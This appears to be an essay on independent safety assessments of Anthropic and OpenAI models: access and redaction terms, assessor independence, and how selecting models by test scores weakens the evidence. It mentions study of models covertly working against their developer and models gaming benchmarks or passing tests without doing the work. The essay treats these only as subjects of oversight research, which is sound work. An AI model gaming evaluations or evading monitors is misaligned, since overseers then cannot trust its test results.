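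The redaction terms were wider than the October announcement suggests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

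The access produced findings that the public would not otherwise have had. Anthropic said in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

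In September, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be a meaningful check. METR is small, some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to decline the work under the standards for financial auditors. The November reports are some evidence against the charge that METR would go easy on Anthropic, but they don't address the objection that METR lacks the authority of bank examiners, whom a bank can't send away.

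OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors with narrower assignments. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish what employees say, unless it can establish the point independently |
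| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | The first phase covers only this run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations work | Six weeks with a few models, selected evaluations and the models' raw reasoning | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

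Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, and its unredacted report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also treats the right to explain its own limits as essential. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but considers it well short of Altman's promise, and he thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work.

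In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Talking to employees matters because they can point out what an assessor has failed to look for. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

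An independent assessor can still rely on measures that are not independent. Transluce will mostly examine evaluations that OpenAI designed, and its findings will cover how models behave in tests, not harm to anyone. METR can run its own searches and experiments within the training run, which gives it a better chance of finding failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors both miss.

### Selecting by an outside measure

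Assessors also hope developers will act on their findings. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for security flaws. But if the developer adjusts a model until the assessor's test no longer finds a problem, it has selected the model by that test, so the final result is weaker evidence than the first.

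Choosing between model versions by their scores on hidden tests also brings back the optimizer's curse. The version with the highest score will usually be less acceptable to maintainers than its score suggests, and new tests of the same kind would correct only the part of that gap due to luck.

As with best-of-n sampling, comparing more versions makes it more likely that the highest-scoring one relies on a rare exploit, such as passing the tests without doing the work. Using the tests as a training reward is even riskier.

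In METR's comparison, scores on the SWE-bench tests rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate, as one would expect if developers had been optimising for such benchmarks. METR treats this as weak evidence. The standard error is 5.5 points, and the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that led the field at their release. In METR's work at Anthropic, scores on a combined index of benchmarks were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate for Anthropic's models, but at 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. One explanation METR offers is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do.

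Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. Publishing which measures influenced training and selection would help, because outsiders could then discount those measures and look at the rest.

Selecting a system by a measure does the least damage when the measure is close to what the principal wants. Suppose a shop tries several versions of its sales assistant and keeps the one that earns the most profit. That version may have been lucky, which a second trial would correct, but the shop can't have high measured profit and low real profit unless its accounts are wrong. Profit doesn't measure how well the assistant serves customers, so someone acting for them would have to count refunds, complaints or money wasted. They would learn most from whichever of these the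 shop had not used to choose the assistant.

Developers can protect one measure by keeping it out of every decision until the model is final. This means they can't use it to improve that model. If the result is bad and they go back to training, they have used the measure once for selection and will need another to test whether the next version is better.
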